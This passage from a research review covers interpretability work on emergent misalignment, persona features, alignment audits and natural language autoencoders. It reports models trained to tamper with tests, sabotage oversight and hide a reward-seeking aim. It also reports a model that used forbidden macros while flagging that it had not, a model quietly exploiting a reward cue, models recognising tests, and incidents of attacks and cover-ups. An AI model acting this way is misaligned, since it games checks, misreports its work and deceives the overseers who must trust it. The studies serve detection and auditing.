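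Six of the other nine features relate at least loosely to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for scathing reviews. The team compared the features' effects by steering with each one on a wider set of tests. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for three steered versions of GPT-4o and three fine-tuned ones. The training data for the health and maths models was obviously wrong.

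| Behaviour (%) | Steered: toxic persona | Steered: sarcasm/satire | Steered: scathing review | Trained: health | Trained: maths | Trained: insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 38 | 6 | 60 | 61 | 20 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 43 | 10 | 96 | 95 | 14 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34 | 59 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 22 |
| Getting facts wrong | 0 | 22 | 4 | 84 | 89 | 12 |
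| Preferring the worse job applicant | 0 | 20 | 77 | 0 | 67 | 0 |

Steering with the toxic persona feature affected the overall score about as much as training on wrong health advice did. But the steered model never got facts wrong, while training on the health data taught models to do so. Steering with the scathing-review feature barely affected the overall score but made the model choose the worse of two job applicants 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that no single feature reproduces the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature may account for much of the malice, but fine-tuning also changed other things.

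"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers would then strengthen a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes those answers more likely, and the model would also show more of the character's other behaviours.

To test this, they steered the ordinary GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Wrong answers became more likely in every dataset, and correct ones became less likely in almost all of them. Raising this feature would therefore help the model fit the wrong answers during fine-tuning. The steered model still gave no false facts in the tests, so the feature seems to make wrong answers somewhat more likely without making them the most likely answers.

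### Recognising a misaligned model

The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This result is partly circular, because the team had ranked features by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because the team did not use them in the ranking, and the feature identified them too.

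The misalignment score already separates these models, so a feature is more useful when a model's answers still look normal. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data to see how much incorrect data it took for the score and the feature to respond. Misalignment became noticeable when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data.

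The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model sabotaged oversight in 46% of cases, compared with 23% for the honest model, and pretended to have used tools it lacked in 18%, compared with 7%.

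Steering with the toxic persona feature increased sabotage but not the pretence about tools. Steering with a different feature, active on conversations in which one character deceives another, increased both. Developers might therefore be able to detect from a rise in the toxic persona feature that training has gone wrong, without being able to predict what the model will do.

The search for the feature also started from prompts already known to reveal the problem. In a more realistic version, the team ranked features using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100, so someone reading through the list could have found them. Showing that they affect behaviour would still require testing that behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because the fault was conspicuous and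 the training was short and narrow.

### Features that bad training weakens

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupre la Tour used the same method to examine the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Strengthening several of them made misaligned models behave well again. The most effective feature, #-1, had also fallen the most. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while strengthening the other effective features increased incoherence.

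OpenAI calls feature #-1 the "assistant persona" feature. It activates most strongly on the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. The web pages that activate it contain instructions and explanations in a tone much like ChatGPT's. Steering the model toward the feature produces clear, neutral advice, and steering away from it produces whimsical, abstract answers.

Weakening these features in ordinary GPT-4o often caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that they protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it. But the difference could also arise if both features contribute to a single decision. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer when its toxic persona activity exceeds its assistant activity by more than 2. The numbers in this table are invented.

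| Invented case | Toxic persona | Assistant | Difference | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 3 | −3 | No |
| Ordinary model, assistant feature removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ordinary model, toxic persona raised | 6 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| After bad training | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| After bad training, assistant feature restored | 4 | 3 | 1 | No |

Here the loss of the assistant feature contributes to misalignment, because without that loss the difference after bad training would be only 1. But removing the feature from the ordinary model has no visible effect.

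The success of restoring #-1 is also limited evidence about the cause of the misalignment, because strongly steering the model towards neutral, practical advice might suppress malice whatever its cause. Some of the other features that helped have no obvious link to an assistant, such as one for sad news and one for formal legal and financial documents.

### Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt

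Model diffing needs two versions of a model, and the features that change most may have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to address both problems, working with a model fine-tuned on wrong health information. They found prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers. They then looked for features that favoured the bad answer over the good one.

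Let $g$ be the gradient of the bad answer's log-loss with respect to the activation at one token of the prompt, and $g'$ the same gradient for the good answer. The activation $a$ is identical in both cases, because the model has read the same prompt and not yet begun to answer. Subtracting one attribution from the other therefore gives

$$\Delta_i = -\big((g-g')\cdot d_i\big)\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big),$$

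where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The researchers averaged this over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs.

Suppose the activation is 2 units above average along a feature's direction. If the gradient along that direction is −0.3 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, the difference in attribution is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. A feature with a gradient of −0.5 for both answers scores zero, since it makes both equally more likely. This filters out features that help the model write any answer to the question. Because the comparison uses only the prompt's tokens, it can miss a feature that first becomes active partway through an answer.

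In steering tests, the top 100 features by this measure included more that could cause or reduce misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. Both experiments used random features as a baseline.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing were surprised that the same feature ranked first in both experiments. Among the top 100 features in each experiment, it also had the strongest effect when used to steer an aligned model towards the behaviour being studied, increasing misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%.

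Different evidence about the feature suggests different names for it. Its top-activating passages are long political arguments about policy and ideology. The words it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". Strengthening it makes the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature, which fits the words and answers better than the passages. Someone who looked only at the passages would probably have called it "political commentary" and might not have tested whether it caused aggressive or inflammatory answers.

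Even "provocative" doesn't explain why the feature makes a model agree with users too readily. The feature may represent something broader, such as extreme or emotional language, which could appear as hostility in one conversation and excessive praise in another. Testing it on harmless exaggeration, such as gushing about a holiday, would help settle this. Until then, the 53% result shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but not that it represents misalignment. A developer who suppressed it to stop malice might also make the model less willing to argue a point forcefully.

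### The same search in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the OpenAI experiments on the same model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open chat models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. This comparison cancels out changes that come only from training on a particular field, such as medicine.

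Training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment. The team used labels to choose about 30 candidates per model from the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field. A fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when strengthened. The table compares the misalignment caused by the best feature in each model with the highest misalignment from fine-tuning in any of the three fields. The team's eight questions and grading rule differ from OpenAI's, so the percentages are not comparable with those for GPT-4o.

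| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with steering (%) | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 26.7 |

The paper's summary gives lower fine-tuning figures for Llama and Qwen than the full results do, which makes steering appear stronger than fine-tuning in Llama. In the full results, steering did better only in the two Gemma models.

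The Gemma 3 feature closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. It activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant and, when strengthened, makes the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. The other models' strongest features are less like a single villainous character and include features for moralising about gender and for flattering propaganda. Misalignment can therefore take different forms in different models.

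Vetter and colleagues also ran a stricter random control than most earlier studies. They drew 50 features per model from the same pool of strongly changed features, ignoring their labels. In the three smaller models, these features produced coherent misalignment in 0.06 to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. How much a feature had changed did not predict its effect. Choosing by label helped here, although about four in five of the chosen features still failed.

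To reverse misalignment, the team steered the models against the features that had caused it. Steering against the Gemma 3 jailbreak feature reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 5% in the medical model, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal one. Using a feature about AI colonisation instead worked better in the legal model (9%) and about as well in the other two, although this feature was weaker at causing misalignment. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, steering against the feature that caused the most misalignment failed to restore good behaviour across the three fields.

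Strengthening features that bad training had weakened also reduced misaligned answers in these models, as it had in GPT-4o. In the medical version of Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. In Qwen, strengthening a feature for safety warnings cut them from 20.7% to 2.5%.

### Which texts activate the features

If persona features form during pretraining, the text that activates them may show what they were learned from. Vetter and colleagues ran one million web pages through the four models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated, on average, each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The pages came from an open collection of training text because the models' developers have not published their own training data.

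Many of the top pages were about villains, often from role play or fan sites. Others were about coercion and domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and stories that present violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm fired on pages that covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. A filter that removed pages about crime or violence would miss many of these.

These rankings show what activates the features now, which may differ from what created them. To test causation more directly, the team fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 pages for each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned and often wrote something like a web page instead of an answer. Tidying the pages and pairing them with suitable questions did not produce coherent misalignment either. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3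 model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

The results changed when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. After training on questions and answers based on random pages at the same learning rate, 4.0% were misaligned, so the subject matter contributed to the effect.

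Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that model-written answers do this more efficiently than web text. They cannot tell whether the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text is responsible. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training GPT-4o on human-written data barely activated the toxic persona feature. This training produced some misaligned answers, but mostly in models that had also become less coherent.

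Changing the pretraining text would be a more direct test, but Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do so. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this for text about AI, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later chat training weakened these effects but did not remove them. These results show that pretraining text can influence alignment, but not whether it does so through persona features or whether stories about human villains have the same effect.

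### Other explanations

The toxic persona feature might also become more active for a simpler reason than the one Wang and colleagues give. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) starts from the fact that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Training that strengthens one feature therefore also partly strengthens others with similar directions. In several open models, features tied to data that causes misalignment lay closer to features for harmful behaviour than features tied to harmless data did. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing examples chosen by a language model.

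On this account, a harmful feature could rise just because it lies close to one that the training needs. The experiment in which steering made wrong answers more likely doesn't rule this out, because if moving along the needed direction helps the model predict those answers, moving along a nearby one will too. The two explanations are also compatible. Features for bad advice and for bad characters may be close together because the two appear together in text.

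*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play distinct and consistent characters, rather than making it adopt one bad character. It tests this by giving models a questionnaire about moral values while they play different roles, then measuring how much the answers vary between roles and how consistent they are within each role. Repeating the questionnaire while steering against the toxic persona feature could help distinguish the two accounts. If the feature is the main cause, the ability to play different characters should recover along with the model's behaviour.

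### Does the feature control misalignment?

In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Wang and colleagues write that the toxic persona feature "most strongly controls emergent misalignment". The claim is well supported in the sense that researchers can change the behaviour by changing the feature. The effect is large, and Vetter and colleagues reproduced it in other models with a good random baseline. The evidence that bad fine-tuning causes misalignment through this feature is incomplete.

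The reverse experiment is the weak point in the evidence. OpenAI reports that steering against the toxic persona feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Even in the insecure-code model, the steering was not equivalent to an ablation, because strong negative steering can push the activation far below its normal level, as with the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The result shows that strong negative steering prevents misalignment in that model, but not that the feature's rise during fine-tuning caused the misalignment.

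A stricter test would be to train a model on bad advice while holding the toxic persona feature at its original level. If misalignment still emerged, the feature could not be the only cause. The feature may also not be enough on its own to cause misalignment at ordinary strengths. After Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on a small amount of correct health advice, misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.5%, but the feature stayed above its original level.

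The route to misalignment may also depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and report that the method affects whether training engages the direction. They also added the direction to another model that shared only the same pretraining, which made 2.83% of that model's answers misaligned. This supports the idea that such directions come from pretraining, though the effect is small.

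Controlling misalignment doesn't require an SAE either. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who built a misalignment direction from misaligned and aligned answers in the same way as the refusal direction. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made several different misaligned models behave better. Ablating the direction comes closer to testing whether it is necessary for misalignment than pushing against the toxic persona feature does. The SAE's advantage was in suggesting what had changed, by giving Wang and colleagues separate candidates, such as toxic characters, sarcasm and scathing reviews, whose different effects they could test. They say it got them further, and faster, than simpler methods had.

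## Using features to audit models for hidden problems

In an alignment audit, auditors check whether a model has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend, often before the model is released. Wang and colleagues already knew that their copies of GPT-4o were misaligned when they looked for the cause. Auditors usually know less than that, and may have no example of the problem and no idea what it is.

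Features may be better suited to auditing than to detecting harmful prompts. A monitor has to be right about each prompt, but an auditor can use a feature as a lead and test it against other evidence, such as the model's answers or its training data. Google DeepMind's team found the stray question marks in its harmless prompts in much this way, from one odd feature that it could check against the data. If each of 50 shortlisted features had an independent 5% chance of pointing to a real problem, the chance that at least one did would be $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. A monitor whose alarms were right 5% of the time would be far less useful.

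Wrong leads still take time to check. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden problems, since the SAE may not have a feature for the problem.

### A model trained to hide its aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a test of auditing in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed its reward model would score highly, and to conceal this. (A reward model scores answers during training, as a stand-in for human judgement.)

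*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training for a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a bias against advising people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why. Marks and colleagues found that their model also acted on biases it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general aim as well as the particular habits.

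Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The successful teams combined SAEs with searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. Because there were few teams and they used many tools, the game is better evidence for the value of access than for any one method.

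Features helped investigators by leading them to relevant text. An investigator who noticed a suspicious feature could look up the passages on which it fired most strongly, some of which came from the invented documents. But investigators could also find these documents by searching the training data for "reward model". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that SAEs may have worked here as a complicated form of semantic search, which retrieves text by its meaning.

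Bricken and colleagues found supporting evidence when they replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave the agents an SAE. The agents could succeed when the SAE's training text included the invented documents, but failed when it did not. This is a serious limitation for real audits. A model that picked up a bad aim by accident would probably not have been trained on an article explaining that aim, so a feature could not lead auditors to one.

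Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on generic text. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate under any combination of tools. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for reward-model bias. The agents could therefore use it to confirm that the recipes were odd, but not to find out why.

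Plain search of the pretraining text worked well. Agents often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the invented documents almost at once. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had arisen there and spent most of their searches on it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic used features to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in September 2025. The model sometimes remarked that a test scenario looked artificial, so it might have been behaving well because it had noticed the test. In the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, Anthropic used prompts from tests for misaligned behaviour to compare feature activity at earlier and later points in training. OpenAI used the same kind of comparison in its search for persona features. Features related to fake or suspicious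 content were among those that had strengthened most in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

*Neurons for Desperation*, a newsletter's account of remarks by an Anthropic researcher, also describes such a result. When the team turned off units that respond to apparent tests, the model started "doing more bad stuff". The account gives no rates and mentions no controls, so it adds little beyond the direction of the effect.

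Suppressing features that represent a situation as fake could increase misbehaviour by removing a cue for caution, or simply by disrupting the model, so the experiment needs a control that suppresses unrelated but equally active features. Even a well-controlled increase is hard to translate into a prediction about ordinary use. The suppression may also make the model worse at detecting fraud and manipulation, an ability it would still have in real situations.

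The work had influence beyond Anthropic. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda put it first among the case studies that had shaped his thinking about how to do interpretability. The work addressed a question that mattered for a model about to be released, and the answer affected how far people could trust the other tests.

### Explanations in place of features

An auditor with an SAE still has to work out what each feature means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about several existing tools, whose results "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives the auditor a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features.

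Like an SAE, an NLA has two halves. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the explanation back into an activation. Both begin as copies of the language model under study. Training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately from its text. This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both halves on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. In early experiments without this step, some NLAs produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

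They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Training on summaries usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. They still miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation, so an NLA has a reconstruction error just as an SAE does.

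The verbaliser and reconstructor could also have developed a private code, in which the choice of words carried information that a human reader would miss. To check, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the score much, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What the explanations suggested about Claude Opus 4.6

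Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model switched to Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" was probably not the trigger, because the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the model had reached that word, and replacing it with "champagne" did not stop the switch. In five conversations, each involving a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it.

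The model seemed to focus heavily on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The team suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The team used the explanations to decide where to look, but the evidence for the diagnosis comes from the training data.

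In another case, SAE features provided the check. Testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

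The researchers tested the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which applies gradient-based attribution to features throughout the model. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. It contributed more to the final answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. This result agrees with the NLA's explanation, which was produced by a different method.

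The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying example. The model was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a variable indicating that it had not. The NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

The team studied this kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a toy problem. The user asks for an odd number, but a line in the system prompt indicates that even numbers earn a reward. Opus almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation at one token of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference gave them a steering direction:

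$$\Delta = R(z_{\mathrm{edited}}) - R(z_{\mathrm{original}}).$$

Adding this direction at the same token produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did, and every answer was still a number. The edit contained no mention of odd numbers, so the direction cannot have worked just by promoting a word. This is causal evidence that the explanation captured something the model used in the toy problem. There is no comparable test for the interpretation of the model's motive in the macro case.

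### Errors in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain made-up details. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records cited a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

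Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors because they had the passage to check against. Nobody has a record of what a model was thinking, so a claim about its motives might be wrong more often or less often than a claim about Korean history. They advise reading for themes and giving more weight to what recurs.

The same difficulty affects their main application, which is finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that it does. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model judge whether the explanation referred to an evaluation. A response counted as aware if any of the 50 explanations did. By this measure, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected a test.

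The method counts a response if the judge flags even one of its 50 explanations, so the result is sensitive to small error rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently of one another, it would flag about 40% of responses that contained no awareness. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, which is not precise enough to rule out a 1% error rate. Better evidence comes from real coding sessions, where the method flagged only 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But with a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so an evaluation that scores slightly above 5% is not clearly above the rate for real sessions.

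The team also changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. They steered it along a direction obtained by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, steering in this direction raised the NLA's measure and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. These results support a link between the measure and the model's suspicion, but the percentages should not be read as probabilities that the model believes it is in a test.

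One exception was a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, where the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling explains part of this, since the explanations covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. But even explanations taken right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Explanations that don't mention suspicion are therefore not proof that the model had none.

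### NLAs in the auditing game

The model with the concealed aim allowed a direct comparison between NLAs and SAEs. Agents with an NLA could identify the aim without access to the training data, and the NLA also helped agents that could search the full data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's explanations at tokens throughout the answer, and found the chocolate described as a known bias of reward models. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits, but it did help them connect a habit with the reason for it.

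The NLA had an advantage in this comparison because it began as a copy of the suspect model, which had been trained on text about the fictional Oxford study, while the SAE was trained only on generic text. The NLA might therefore have been repeating information from that training instead of reading it from the activation. However, NLAs trained on a later layer named particular biases but did not mention reward models, although they started with the same information. This suggests that an NLA's output depends on the activation it receives. Starting from a copy may even be useful for auditing, since a developer can always copy the model it is investigating.

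The scoring needs a similar qualification, because its rule accepts an explanation naming reward-model bias as proof, which suits a tool that writes explanations. The researchers adapted the rule from an earlier one after finding that the earlier one gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. However, they fixed the new rule before applying it to all the runs, and an agent with an SAE could have earned the same credit.

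### Going back to neurons

Both SAEs and NLAs require training a second model. A simpler possibility is to use the neurons that the language model already has. A neuron is one of the units inside an MLP, and in most current models the output of the MLP is a plain sum over its neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde x) = \sum_j a_j w_j,$$

where $a_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation and $w_j$ is a fixed vector. This looks much like an SAE's reconstruction, with $w_j$ in the role of the decoder direction. But the sum is exact, so there is no reconstruction error.

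Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons look more orderly when judged by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Its automated description, which is based on when it fires, does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

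The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), applies this to safety work in open models. Shone and Dunlap, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and readouts of what they contribute to the output.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features also tend to do worse than trained probes. This counts less against the neurons, because choosing them required neither labels nor a second network. For steering, the neurons' output vectors did about as well as trained methods.

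Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. These included backdoors, which stay inactive until a trigger appears, and emergent misalignment. The neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, which fits OpenAI's idea that bad training strengthens a persona the model already had. This reuse also makes the comparison easier to interpret, since a neuron that changed its function completely would need a new description.

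Another case study examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who looked only at the model's answers on a test of that knowledge could wrongly conclude that it was gone. Looking at neurons was useful here because a test score cannot show how the model came to give worse answers.

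### Goodfire's argument for neurons

The most ambitious case for neurons comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. The standard view was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, so researchers need something like an SAE to separate them. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts acquired them in sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

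In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. He presents the essay's argument as a working hypothesis.

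Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements on a larger Qwen model. This model sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

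Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and its description misclassifies 5% of the passages where it fires strongly and 5% of the rest. Using the description to find strongly activating passages in ordinary text would turn up about 50 wrong ones for each right one. In a stricter test from the same study, a model used a neuron's description to simulate its activity token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

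A reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), disputes how far the sparsity result extends. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for a token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons, so it had to keep about 20 times as many. Larger models are thus sparser in relative terms, but an auditor who wanted to account for everything active on one token would have far more neurons to examine.

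That matters less if the auditor wants to explain one behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an answer. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb form, though a refusal or a deceptive answer might involve many more.

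### How Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, and SAEs were central to that plan. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

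Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems where they can measure progress. Research on SAEs continued, and in June 2026 Anthropic published work from its fellowship programme on SAEs for activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, which is a more natural unit for an auditor than a single token.

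Lindsey gives two pressing reasons for the change. The first is that developers can learn less from what models write, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second is that models have caused real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it publicly.

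These investigations need stronger evidence than a search for leads does. A misleading feature or NLA explanation early in an audit may waste a few hours of the investigators' time. But if they repeat the mistake in a public account of why a model attacked a company's systems, developers may retrain the model to fix a problem it never had.

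## Experiments that try to prove a feature's label wrong

A label usually comes from passages that activate a feature, so similar passages will tend to fit it. Researchers can test the label more strictly by looking for text that fits it but doesn't activate the feature, or text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. Few of these tests have directly involved refusal or deception, so how far each result applies to safety depends on the model and behaviour tested.

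### Inserting words and writing counterexamples

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, published in January 2026, Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that supposedly represent reasoning. They studied six open models, including chat versions of Gemma 3, across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they compared feature activity on worked solutions with activity on ordinary web text and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. Earlier studies had found "reasoning features" in a similar way.

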